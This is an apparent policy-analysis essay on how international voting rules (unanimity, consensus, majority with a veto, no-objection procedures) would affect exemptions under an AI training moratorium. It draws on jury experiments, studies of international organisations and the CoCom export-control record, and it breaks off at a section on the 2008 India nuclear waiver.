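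These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that both mistakes are equally bad. If states think a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, those with doubts approve only 41% of the time, and unanimity passes 40% of safe applications and 0.04% of unsafe ones. Requiring twelve votes out of fifteen would still do better, passing 94% of safe applications and 0.009% of unsafe ones. (For an unsafe application, the chance of exactly twelve votes is 455 · 0.3¹² · 0.7³, or 0.0083%, and the higher totals add only 0.0009%.) States would stop second-guessing their experts altogether only if they thought a wrongful approval was about 683,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Some people hold views about superintelligence that imply a ratio of that size, and the paradox would not apply to governments that shared those views.

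The model also assumes that jurors vote once, without talking, and that a failure to agree counts as an acquittal. Coughlan (2000) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that real juries talk and can end in a mistrial. If a mistrial does no harm and leads to a new vote, or if jurors with very similar aims can talk first, unanimity can make good use of everyone's information. Diplomats are closer to Coughlan's jurors in some ways, because they have weeks to talk and can place a hold. But their aims differ, and their best evidence about a foreign laboratory may be secret. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

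Few foreign ministries will solve for s, but their officials could follow a rough version of the reasoning. An official who has doubts about a file may assume that the Americans would have objected if it were really dangerous.

### Leaving the objection to someone else

A state can also stay silent even when it is certain that an application is unsafe. Objecting takes staff time and offends the sponsor, who may later review the objector's own application. If one objection is enough to block the exemption, every state would prefer that another state make it.

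Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, gave this problem its standard form. Let U be the benefit to each state of blocking the application, and K the cost to any state that objects. A state that objects gets U − K for certain. A state that stays silent gets U only if somebody else objects. If each of the other states stays silent with probability q, that happens with probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. When all states behave alike, they must be indifferent between the two choices:

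U − K = U(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody objects is then

qⁿ = (K/U)^(n/(n−1))

If objecting costs 0.2 of the benefit, each of two states objects with probability 80%, and neither does so 0.2² or 4% of the time. With fifteen states, each objects with probability 11%, and nobody objects 0.2^(15/14) or 17.8% of the time. As the group grows, the figure approaches 20%. More potential objectors make an objection less likely, even though all of them know that the application is unsafe. (Experiments usually confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that the groups fail more often, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).)

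In the formula, cutting the cost of objecting from 0.2 to 0.05 of the benefit brings the failure rate for fifteen states back down to 4%. A secretariat could lower the cost by circulating a technical review that any state can cite, or by keeping objectors' names confidential, although anonymity would also make bad-faith objections easier. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lets the cost fall as more players volunteer, as it might if several governments signed an objection together. A larger group can then be more likely to act than a smaller one, provided the cost is low enough.

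Appointing one state as lead reviewer for each application would also help. The game has other equilibria in which one player always volunteers and the rest rely on it, and with a rota every state would know whose turn it was. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, describe "let-me-do-it" types, who would rather do a good deed themselves than see someone else do it. A government that had built its reputation on AI safety might behave this way without being assigned, and one such government on the council would be enough to solve the problem, at least for the applications it had time to read.

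A rival faces no dilemma, because objecting brings it a private gain. A no-objection procedure is therefore biased in favor of popular countries with no strong competitors. An unsafe application from such a country may pass because nobody wants the quarrel, while a safe one from the United States or China is quite likely to meet an objection.

### Voting against without a veto

Under unanimity and consensus, a state with mild doubts can only block the application or let it through. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose letting each state consent, dissent or veto. The application passes if at least k states consent and none vetoes, so a dissent makes approval harder to reach but does not block it by itself.

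Their introductory example has three voters, who each receive a clue that is right two times out of three. Good and bad proposals are equally likely. With the veto option and a majority requirement, voters with a good clue consent, those with a bad one dissent, and the group makes the best possible use of its three clues. It decides correctly 74% of the time. Under unanimity, the strategic reasoning described by Feddersen and Pesendorfer reduces this to 65%. (Bouton and colleagues give a figure of 88% for unanimity, which matches the ratio of 65 to 74.)

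They prove that when voters share the same aims, majority rule with a veto is never worse than unanimity for anyone, even after each voter has seen its own clue, and that for any given quality of information, some k works perfectly. In the fifteen-state example, that k is ten. States with doubts can dissent honestly, so the results match the two-thirds rule's 99.8% and 0.4%, while every state keeps its veto.

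The Security Council's practice developed in this direction. The UN Charter requires the concurring votes of all five permanent members, but the Council came to accept that an abstention by one of them does not block a resolution. Bouton and colleagues cite a count in which 300 resolutions, over 28% of those adopted between 1946 and 1997, passed without the support of all five. Similarly, the European Union's "constructive abstention" lets a state abstain from a foreign policy decision without blocking it, but the proposal fails if more than a third of the members abstain.

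Self-interested vetoes considerably weaken the case for majority rule with a veto, because the option to dissent without vetoing helps states with honest doubts but does not prevent obstruction. The model includes voters who prefer the status quo whatever the evidence and veto every proposal under either rule. Suppose again that each of the fifteen states has a 5% chance of being such a voter on any application. The chance that none of them is one is only 46.3%. Majority rule with a veto then passes 46.2% of safe applications and 0.2% of unsafe ones, while strategic unanimity passes 33.6% and 4.2%. Majority rule with a veto is still better on both measures, but more than half of safe applications fail under it, and if one member vetoes everything, neither rule passes any application.

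A very cautious state can have the same effect as a hostile one. If a government thinks an unsafe approval would be so bad that no amount of agreement among the others could reassure it, it will veto whatever its experts find. The more worried government on MIRI's two-member council might behave this way.

With only two members, the option to dissent doesn't help. If one state's experts favour an application and the other's oppose it, the odds in the example are 7 to 3 that it is unsafe. The right decision is therefore to refuse, which is already the outcome under unanimity.

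Bouton and colleagues' model also leaves out states that want approval whatever the evidence, such as the sponsor and its close allies. Suppose five of the fifteen states always consent. Approval requires ten votes, so only five of the other ten states need to consent, and if they vote according to their experts' opinions, 15% of unsafe applications pass. Raising the requirement to twelve votes would reduce this to about 1%. Excluding the sponsor's own vote would be a simpler partial fix. The game also has a second equilibrium, in which states ignore the option to dissent and behave exactly as they would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider it less likely, but diplomats who have spent their careers in consensus bodies might well behave this way.

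To deal with obstruction, a rule has to let the group overrule at least one veto. Bouton and colleagues suggest a version of their rule in which an application passes if a majority consents and no more than f states use the strong objection. They conjecture that this version would keep the original's advantages. If each state has a 5% chance of being a rival, increasing f from 0 to 1 raises the share of applications that rivals cannot block from 46% to 83%, and increasing it to 2 raises the share to 96%. But a state with secret evidence of real danger would have to persuade others to join its objection, perhaps by revealing how it got the evidence. The United States and China would also have to accept that they could be overruled.

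## Laboratory and statistical tests of voting rules

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that states with doubts will often approve an application under unanimity, because their vote matters only if everyone else is in favour. Laboratory experiments can test this, unlike records of real exemptions, because the experimenters set the right answer in advance and can count how often groups get it wrong under each rule.

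### Mock juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran mock juries of three and six people, each with some private information about the defendant. Some juries needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and some could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the jurors whose own information pointed to innocence voted to convict, roughly as the model predicts.

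Juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the results with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. One mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a unanimous conviction, while a majority can still convict despite it.

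In the fifteen-state example, suppose each state follows the strategy calculated earlier for unanimity but votes the opposite way by accident 5% of the time, perhaps because somebody misread the file or the instructions from the capital were muddled. Unsafe applications then pass 4.8% of the time instead of 9.0%, but safe ones pass only 34% of the time instead of 72.5%. The same errors barely affect the two-thirds rule, which still passes 98.8% of safe applications and 0.6% of unsafe ones. In this example, errors narrow the gap in unsafe approvals, but unanimity still passes more unsafe applications than the two-thirds rule does. The experiment, however, used much smaller groups and compared unanimity with a majority.

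A newer experiment casts doubt on whether people reason as the model requires. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) compared juries that voted all at once with juries that voted one after another. Jurors learned from the votes they could see, but they did not reliably work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. If officials are similar, few will suppress a doubt because they have reasoned about fourteen hypothetical approvals, but they may well do so after seeing fourteen actual ones. A state that wants its allies to review an application independently would therefore do better to collect all the opinions before revealing any.

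Discussion before the vote makes the choice of rule less important. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members had common interests and in groups whose members had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different results, in the directions theory predicts. When the groups could talk, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Members consistently revealed their private information in public messages, and those messages predicted the group's choice well.

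If all fifteen states want the same thing and truthfully report their experts' opinions, the best decision is to approve the application when at least ten opinions are favourable. Every state can then vote for that decision, whatever its own experts thought, so unanimity works exactly as well as the two-thirds rule.

Experimental subjects have much less reason than governments to hide or distort information. They are usually students who learned their clue a few minutes earlier and will not have to defend their vote to a minister. A government might conceal evidence that an AI laboratory is dangerous because it got the evidence by reading the laboratory's email. It might also exaggerate a risk to delay a rival by six months, and expect its rival to do the same. Goeree and Yariv's groups with conflicting interests come closer to this situation, but their members were competing for small payments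 rather than military advantage.

Discussion also takes time, so members of a body with many applications to review may have reason to stop once they have enough votes. Under simple majority, eight of fifteen states might settle an application without ever hearing from the state whose experts found the problem. Under unanimity, they would have to consult that state before approving the application.

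### Delay, vetoes and volunteers

Buchanan and Tullock argued that unanimity makes agreement harder to reach because each participant can hold out for a better deal. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining*, tested this with small groups dividing a sum of money, where failing to agree was costly. Proposals failed more often when everyone had to consent than when a majority was enough.

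How far that result applies to exemptions depends on whether states are bargaining over benefits or judging safety. There is no correct way to divide a sum of money, so anyone who holds out is asking for a larger share. But whether an antibiotics model is acceptably safe does have a correct answer, and a government that rejects the model may have read the file carefully and judged correctly that it is unsafe. The experiment is a good guide to what happens once a sponsor offers free licences or jobs in return for consent, but it can't show how often sponsors would do this.

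Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe tested their own proposal, majority rule with a veto, in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2017). Groups did better under it than under unanimity, as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that ordinary people will vote "no" without vetoing when they can, rather than treat every doubt as a reason to veto. Diplomats might behave differently, since a government whose parliament opposes an exemption could find it hard to explain why it didn't use its veto.

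Experiments on volunteering give some reassurance about no-objection procedures. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that although each member volunteered less in larger groups, those groups did not end up without a volunteer more often, contrary to Diekmann's model.

A small difference in individual behaviour is enough to produce this result. In the earlier fifteen-state example, raising each state's chance of objecting from 11% to 20% would cut the chance that nobody objects from 17.8% to 3.5% (0.8¹⁵). A few officials who are more conscientious than in the model, or who object by habit, would make a large group fairly safe.

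However, this holds only for states that have read the file. Subjects in these experiments know that the group needs a volunteer because the experimenter tells them, but a government that hasn't read the file doesn't know there is anything to object to. The experiments therefore suggest that the designers of a moratorium should worry more about states that stay silent because nobody has read the file than about states that stay silent to avoid a quarrel.

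### How common consensus is, and why states choose it

Comparisons of real organisations avoid the artificiality of laboratory experiments, but states choose their own voting rules, which makes it hard to isolate a rule's effect. An organisation may have adopted consensus because its members distrusted each other, and that distrust could also explain why it makes so few decisions.

Consensus has become much more common. Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 intergovernmental organisations in *What Consensus?*, a working draft whose figures deserve some caution. Consensus is a primary rule in 27% of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Unanimity remained rare throughout, and is used by 15% of organisations with fewer than thirty members and by none with more than 61. Peace and security organisations rely on consensus most, at 64%, while over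 70% of international banks use weighted majority voting. An AI moratorium has more in common with the security organisations, so negotiators who follow familiar models will probably start from consensus.

In Gould's view, earlier researchers missed this trend because they counted consensus as a kind of unanimity. The charters define consensus in very different ways. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, a state must present its objection as an obstacle to the decision to block consensus. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the chair determines the "sense of the meeting", a position whose supporters have enough votes to win if anyone called for a vote.

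When members of the International Renewable Energy Agency cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the agency's statute treats consensus as achieved if no more than two of them object. This is close to the rule Bouton and colleagues suggested for dealing with obstruction. States have therefore accepted such a rule at least once, though for an agency that promotes wind and solar power, where a member loses little by being overruled.

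Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that states want consensus when they expect to lose votes, even though it lets many others block them. Small countries ask for it where votes depend on wealth, as at the IMF. Great powers ask for it where each country has one vote and developing countries are the majority.

The UN negotiations on the law of the sea are her clearest example of the great powers' side. A group of developing countries that made up well over two thirds of the participants wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the members of the European Economic Community wanted a more inclusive rule, and the developing countries could not make a useful treaty without them. The conference agreed not to vote on matters of substance until a two-thirds majority had declared that all efforts at consensus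 were exhausted. The United States and China would have at least as much leverage in talks on a moratorium.

The statistical support for this argument is weak. Lockwood Payton found 102 organisations whose charters contain a voting rule other than unanimity, of which 18 also provide for consensus. Major powers helped found 78% of those 18, compared with 59% of the rest. With so few cases, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.12). The comparison also doesn't control for other factors, such as the organisation's size or purpose. Gould's larger sample shows no detectable effect of having the United States as a founding member.

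Gould argues that more democratic founders choose consensus more often because it leaves no record of who voted for what, and elected leaders have more reason than autocrats to hide unpopular positions from their public. In her preferred model, the probability that an organisation uses consensus rises from 39% to 62% as its founders' average democracy score rises from −0.1 to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model controls for the number of founders, founding year, US membership and whether the organisation is western European.

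The result is less robust than it looks. When Gould also controls for whether the organisation is a bank or fund, the effect of democracy shrinks by about a fifth and is significant only at the 10% level. She drops that variable because it was a poor test of a different theory, but that is not a good reason to drop it as a control, since banks rarely use consensus and may have unusual members. She also compares the founders' politics with the rule in force in 2012, although some organisations may have changed their rules since they were founded. The data also don't measure secrecy, so democracies might prefer consensus for another reason, such as that their parliaments would object to being outvoted by foreign governments.

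If Gould is right about secrecy, rubber-stamping will be hard to detect. When an exemption is adopted by consensus, the minutes look the same whether forty governments studied it or only the sponsor did. There is also no trace of a state dropping its objection in return for a trade concession. Lockwood Payton thinks consensus makes such deals easier because they leave no trace, though she acknowledges that this also makes them nearly impossible to observe.

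She also points out that most organisations that provide for consensus also allow votes. In seventeen of her eighteen cases, states must try for consensus first and vote if they fail. A state that expects to lose the vote then has reason to settle. The majority requirement therefore has considerable influence even in a body that never votes, and consensus backed by a simple majority vote could work very differently from consensus with no vote to fall back on.

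### Output with and without a veto

The broadest comparison of decision rules and results is *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021). It covers a stratified random sample of thirty organisations, half global and half regional, and counts the decisions each one's main body made from 1980 to 2011.

Sommerer and colleagues compare each organisation with its own past, because raw totals would be misleading when the European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. Their short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with the average of all earlier years. A score of 1 means no change. They also score how far each organisation has given up the national veto, with unanimity or consensus lowest, qualified majority in the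 middle and simple majority highest.

Organisations that moved away from the veto became more productive in the long run. A rise in the voting score from 0.12 to 0.37, enough to move an organisation from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top quarter, goes with an increase of 0.14 in the long-term index. For scale, the European Union's long-term index rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in 2009, and this amounted to about 120 more decisions. Less veto power had no clear effect on the short-term index.

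The estimates control for other possible explanations, including the number of members, staff, policy areas, media attention, the share of democracies and how differently the members vote at the United Nations. They also remove fixed differences between organisations and shocks that affected all of them in the same year. The number of members had no detectable effect on output. This is a little surprising because the formal models predict that unanimity becomes much harder as a group grows, but the estimate averages over organisations with very different rules.

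The timing of a reform also seems to matter. In the short term, extending majority voting was associated with higher output only in organisations that already used it heavily. The published coefficients imply a break-even voting score of about 0.36 (2.351 divided by 6.462), near the top quarter of the sample. Below that score, output fell at first, as Sommerer and colleagues report for the Arab Maghreb Union's 1991 reform. If the pattern is real, states that start a moratorium with consensus and relax the rule later can expect a difficult first year or two after the change. But the coefficients are barely statistically significant, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

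Giving more authority to independent officials was associated with lower output, except in organisations where officials had started with almost no authority. Sommerer and colleagues found no sign that this was because officials were taking decisions that states used to take. They suggest that governments may spend time monitoring officials who pursue their own agenda.

A large increase in access for outsiders such as scientists, companies and campaign groups was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the long-term index where states had kept their vetoes and a rise of 0.24 where they had given up most of them. Outside experts can supply information, but a single state with a veto can still ignore it. For exemptions, this suggests that inviting independent reviewers would do little to break a deadlock between two governments that can each refuse without giving reasons.

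None of this shows that majority voting caused the extra decisions. Comparing each organisation with itself rules out permanent differences, such as the whaling commission's narrow remit, as explanations. But members may agree to majority voting when they have started to get on better, and they might then have decided more under any rule. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions on hazardous chemicals allow a closer comparison, because they have many members in common but different rules for adding a chemical.

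The number of decisions is also a poor measure of success for a body that grants exemptions. Sommerer and colleagues treat growing output as a sign that an organisation is functioning smoothly, though they recognise that some organisations may produce more decisions just to look busy. A council would score very well by approving every training run without reading the files, and might not appear in the data at all if it rejected 120 dangerous runs and published only its approvals. The study does support the narrower claim that vetoes tend to reduce the number of decisions, but whether that amounts to paralysis depends on which decisions were not made.

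The voting score gives consensus and unanimity the same lowest value, so the study can't show whether the difference between them matters. The study also relies on the written rules, which Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge member states sometimes ignore.

Newer datasets could answer some of these questions. *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* covers close to 37,000 policy acts by thirteen organisations between 1980 and 2015. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby's *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* covers more than 22,000 decisions from 1946 to 2023, including decisions made without a vote and failed proposals. Failed proposals are especially useful for detecting paralysis, though the dataset misses any that sponsors dropped before they reached the Assembly. General Assembly resolutions are also mostly recommendations, so states have less reason to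 fight over them than over a permit.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Treaties provide some evidence on the effect of defaults. Many contain an optional commitment, such as letting the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty. Some treaties bind a state to it only if the state declares that it accepts (opting in), and others bind every member that doesn't declare a refusal (opting out). States have the same legal choice under both rules, and a declaration is very easy to make, so a government that knew what it wanted would end up with the same commitment either way.

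Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, found that states are far more likely to end up bound when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. Inertia is the natural explanation, since a ministry with hundreds of treaties to follow will often do nothing. Officials may also read the default as a sign of what other states expect.

Part of the difference probably comes from the treaty negotiators, who may have used opting out for commitments that most states were willing to accept and opting in for those they knew would be controversial. Galbraith's comparison is stronger than a simple survey of treaties because the same kind of commitment appears with both defaults, but nobody assigned the defaults at random.

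The lesson also applies to no-objection procedures. A state that fails to opt out of a treaty clause binds only itself and has to live with the result, but a state that fails to object to an exemption allows somebody else to train a model. A state may have less reason to check an exemption file, because the harm from a mistake would fall on everyone. States could therefore stay silent on exemptions even more often than on treaty commitments.

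## CoCom: unanimity on individual export exceptions, 1949 to 1994

The longest record of governments jointly approving exceptions to a ban is that of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. By the late 1970s its fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of embargoed goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a Communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could stop the sale by objecting.

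CoCom had no treaty and published almost nothing. The best figures come from US government studies of the 1970s, so they cover only a few years and document the American side best. CoCom was also a friendlier setting than an AI moratorium would be, because its members were allies facing a common adversary, whereas the United States and China would be reviewing each other.

### From application to decision

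An exporter applied first to its own government, which could refuse the request or agree to sponsor it. If it agreed, it sent the file to the other members, whose delegates met every week in Paris. They mainly considered whether the buyer might divert the item to a significant military use.

CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days. If there was no decision by then, the case came back automatically two weeks later, and after that the sponsor could extend it week by week. The rules thus let the sponsor decide how long a hold could last, but this gave it little power because ending the hold did not approve the exception. According to a report by President Carter, printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978), an exception passed only once every member that wished to give an opinion had reported no objection.

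CoCom's rule for approving export exceptions was closer to consensus than to the "unanimity" American officials called it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes the rule as requiring only that no member dissent.

An objection often led to negotiation. The sponsor could offer a less powerful model, limits on its use, or visits after the sale. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) reconstructs one such case from the archives. In 1974 the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for offshore oil exploration. The subsidiary applied for a US licence in May 1975, and the United States held up France's request in CoCom while officials looked for safeguards that China would accept. China refused on-site inspections. Control Data eventually proposed stationing a technician with the machine for eighteen months, and the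 Chinese importer agreed in principle but did not grant him unrestricted access.

The United States withdrew its objection in October 1976, seventeen months after the application. It had used its veto to obtain a safeguard, but that may not fully explain the approval. Mao had died the month before, and senior American officials described the sale as a gesture of support for China's new leaders.

CoCom's decisions were not legally binding, so a government whose request failed could declare a "national interest exception" and export the item anyway. A State Department official told the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years. OTA's study, *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), adds that governments far more often kept difficult cases away from the committee, either by deciding that an item needed no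 approval or by approaching other governments directly, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

The low count of twelve open breaches leaves out governments that broke the rules quietly. Gong found that in 1972 France used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China missile-tracking equipment. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short paper from the early 1980s, suggests that CoCom's greatest weakness was perhaps its reliance on exporters and governments to submit their own cases.

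### What CoCom approved and refused

OTA's study gives the outcome of every request from 1974 to 1977. The percentages below exclude cases that were still pending.

| Year | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 (97.8%) | 12 (0.9%) | 16 (1.3%) | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,646 (96.6%) | 22 (1.3%) | 36 (2.1%) | 94 |
| 1976 | 884 (92.5%) | 36 (3.8%) | 36 (3.8%) | 101 |
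| 1977 | 836 (91.8%) | 31 (3.4%) | 44 (4.8%) | 176 |

The figures for 1975 are doubtful. Carter's report to the House committee counts 1,276 new requests that year, too few to produce 1,646 approvals even with the 109 cases left over from 1974. For 1977, another of OTA's tables gives 886 approvals, but Carter's report agrees with the 836 shown here. Approvals rose again to 1,035 in 1978.

In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 refused cases. Other members refused no American requests in any of the four years, although the United States filed over 40% of all requests in 1976 and nearly 40% in 1977. CoCom approved 98.6% of the American requests it completed in 1977, compared with 87.2% of those from other members.

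Approved exceptions were worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. Even in 1977, they were less than 1% of members' exports to the embargoed countries. Computers made up much of the value.

| Year | All approved exceptions | Approved computer requests | Computers' share, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $124 million | $66 million | 39% |
| 1973 | $106 million | $80 million | 50% |
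| 1974 | $119 million | $120 million | 66% |
| 1975 | $185 million | $147 million | 64% |
| 1976 | $162 million | $123 million | 52% |
| 1977 | $214 million | $168 million | 63% |

These columns cannot all describe the same set of cases. In 1974 the value for computers exceeds the total that should include it, and the published shares don't match the dollar values in any year. According to a footnote, the shares for 1973 to 1975 leave out four very large sales that never took place, but that doesn't explain the other years. On either measure, computers made up at least half of the value from 1973 onwards.

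### Was the high approval rate a sign of careless review?

An approval rate above 90% could mean that members barely read the files. For allied requests, the American response makes this hard to believe. GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, examined 76 requests from other members. Of these, 45 needed no separate US licence and had usable records. The United States put its answer on hold for an average of 36 days in those cases. The slowest of the other members averaged less than one day. (The sample deliberately included every refusal and withdrawal from the second half of 1977, so typical cases moved faster.)

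The other members' speed is harder to interpret. Most of their delegates could decide requests themselves, so a quick answer might have come from an expert who knew the product. But some American officials suspected that allies were leaving Washington to do the detailed review and take the blame for refusals. In 1977, only one request was refused without an American objection, which fits that suspicion.

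CoCom seems to have worked roughly like a volunteer's dilemma in which one member always acts. If the fourteen members other than the sponsor had each reviewed requests independently, with even a 1% chance of objecting, they would have blocked 13% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁴), but CoCom refused under 4%. In practice, an ally's request usually had to satisfy only its own government and the United States.

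This arrangement left American requests without an equally strict outside reviewer. US agencies had already screened them using the same criteria they applied to allied requests, so most may have been sound. But the lack of refusals doesn't show whether the other members would have caught an unsound one.

Much of the careful review also turned out to be routine. When the State Department asked its Paris delegation to recommend decisions, 25 of its 27 recommendations matched the position the Washington agencies later reached. Letting the delegation decide cases with clear precedents would have saved a lot of time. But it would have risked mistakes in cases like the other two, and a moratorium might need a full review of every application to catch the few that should be refused.

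There is good evidence that members also withheld or changed weak cases. According to Carter's report, 2 to 4% of requests were refused, 3 to 5% were withdrawn, and members revised "many more" during the committee's review. The report doesn't give the number of revisions, which would be a better measure of scrutiny than the number of refusals.

Withdrawals look much more important when measured by value than by number of cases, because a case could be anything from a shipment of nickel powder to a factory. In 1976 sponsors withdrew only 36 requests, but these were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved.

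A large sale could also fail without a recorded refusal. In 1973 West Germany and the Soviet Union agreed on the economic terms for a $600 million nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad. Britain and the United States objected in CoCom in January 1975, partly because the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections of its reactors. The West German government abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because of a dispute over electricity for West Berlin. Many observers thought the American objections were the real reason, but German officials disagreed about whether CoCom had ultimately approved the plant.

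Filtering therefore explains the high approval rate for allied requests better than carelessness does. The evidence of carelessness is stronger for smaller items, which members could export without a vote if they reported the sales afterwards. According to GAO, these "administrative exceptions" were worth about $100 million a year, half as much as the exceptions that went through the committee. The reports arrived 18 months late on average, and the United States gave them only a cursory look.

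### Delays and suspicions of commercial motives

The American review that made CoCom's scrutiny credible also slowed its decisions. In the first half of 1977, the United States decided 41 of 202 requests by their first discussion date and another 31 within the two-week extension. The remaining 130, or 64%, took longer. The State Department could not answer until the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury agreed. An ally's request therefore needed unanimity among five US departments as well as among CoCom's members.

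The United States also required a separate licence whenever another country re-exported American goods or components. In GAO's sample, requests that needed this licence averaged 189 days, compared with 57 for the rest. At least three governments began telling their firms to get the American licence before applying to CoCom, and some firms looked for substitutes for American parts. Sponsoring governments also caused some of the delay. In five cases that the United States held for more than 90 days, American licensing officers said the files were incomplete, and the sponsoring governments took between 85 and 266 days to supply the missing information.

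Allies complained that the United States was slowing their sales while seeking exceptions for its own companies. French officials told OTA that a country would block a rival's new product until its own industry could make one. After Kaliningrad, some Europeans suspected that Washington had wanted to protect Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer. OTA pointed out that a ban on reactor sales to the Soviet Union would also have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell there.

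Carter's report conceded that the complaint was understandable, because the United States was filing about half of the requests and many of them broke new ground, but it denied any commercial intent. The number of requests had an innocent explanation, since American firms led the market in computers, which were among the items most often on the embargo list. The procedure also hurt American exporters. A presidential task force estimated that seeking CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to their cases.

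An expert panel later investigated the charge for the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, published in 1987, and found no evidence for it on visits to Europe and Asia. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because CoCom kept its reasons secret and a commercial objection could easily be presented as a military one. The refusals that Carter's report describes do fit CoCom's stated purpose. Several involved equipment for making transistors or integrated circuits, and one involved a computer for users who worked for the Soviet armed forces. Slow bureaucracy is enough to explain most of the delays, and some allies had accepted that explanation by the late 1970s, but the delays still harmed any company that lost a sale while waiting.

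The clearest commercial objection in the archives was to a request from the United States, which asked CoCom in July 1978 to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 computer to a Chinese factory. Japan objected that it should sponsor the sale, because the main parts were made outside the United States and IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled them. West Germany supported Japan. Gong reports that the United States withdrew its request in September, Japan filed one for the same computer, and CoCom approved it. Some of the withdrawals in CoCom's statistics may therefore have had nothing to do with security.

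Reviewing a file could also give competitors useful information, because governments of smaller members often lacked technical experts and asked their own companies for advice. Sponsors removed confidential details first, but the National Academies panel found that the practice still made exporters suspicious.

### The China backlog

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for embargoed goods going to the Soviet Union. But sales to China grew quickly, and by early 1985 they had overwhelmed the committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade* reported that the United States was filing 70% of all applications and had 877 cases pending, 807 of them for China. One American official complained of year-long delays for even the simplest technology.

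Neither the United States nor its main allies opposed most of this trade. President Reagan had approved more liberal exports to China in 1983, and France, West Germany and Britain wanted to ease the rules further. The cases stalled because each one still needed a review, so a committee can stall even when no member uses its veto to obstruct it.

CoCom's members kept the veto but reduced the number of cases that needed a vote. In 1985 they agreed to process exports to China faster and set a more lenient technical threshold, known as the China Green Line. A member only had to notify the committee of exports below that threshold. The equivalent in an AI moratorium would be a class exemption, which would reduce the workload but carry the loophole risk described earlier.

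The veto also applied to the embargo list itself. Adding or removing an item required every member's consent, so a single government could keep an obsolete product under control. The 1987 panel thought this was a mistake, because members who no longer believed in a restriction would pretend to support it and enforce it badly. It suggested letting members remove items without unanimous agreement, and having some items drop off the list at each review unless the members agreed to keep them.

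CoCom already had a weaker version of that idea. If a product had been in commercial use in the West for five years, a proposal to remove it from the control list passed unless another member submitted a counterproposal. This shifted the effort from the state that wanted to lift the restriction to the one that wanted to keep it, though a single determined state could still keep it in place.

CoCom's members allowed one another to veto their export cases, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement later succeeded it.

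## Consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members reviewed individual sales. Two later bodies also required that no member object, but applied this rule to other decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary group of countries that export nuclear material and technology. Its members decide by consensus what their common export guidelines require, whom to admit, and whether to waive a guideline for a particular country. A waiver resembles an exemption for a class of training runs, because one decision lifts the guideline for every later sale of the same kind.

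The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). Its founding rules, reprinted in its *Basic Documents* (2015), require consensus for all joint decisions, including changes to the control lists and the admission of new members. But each government alone decides whether to allow an export, and it may approve a sale that another member has refused. It must notify the others, within 60 days, only if it licenses a sensitive item that a fellow member refused in an essentially identical deal during the previous three years. Wassenaar therefore provides evidence about how consensus affects rule changes, but not exemptions.

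### The 2008 waiver for India

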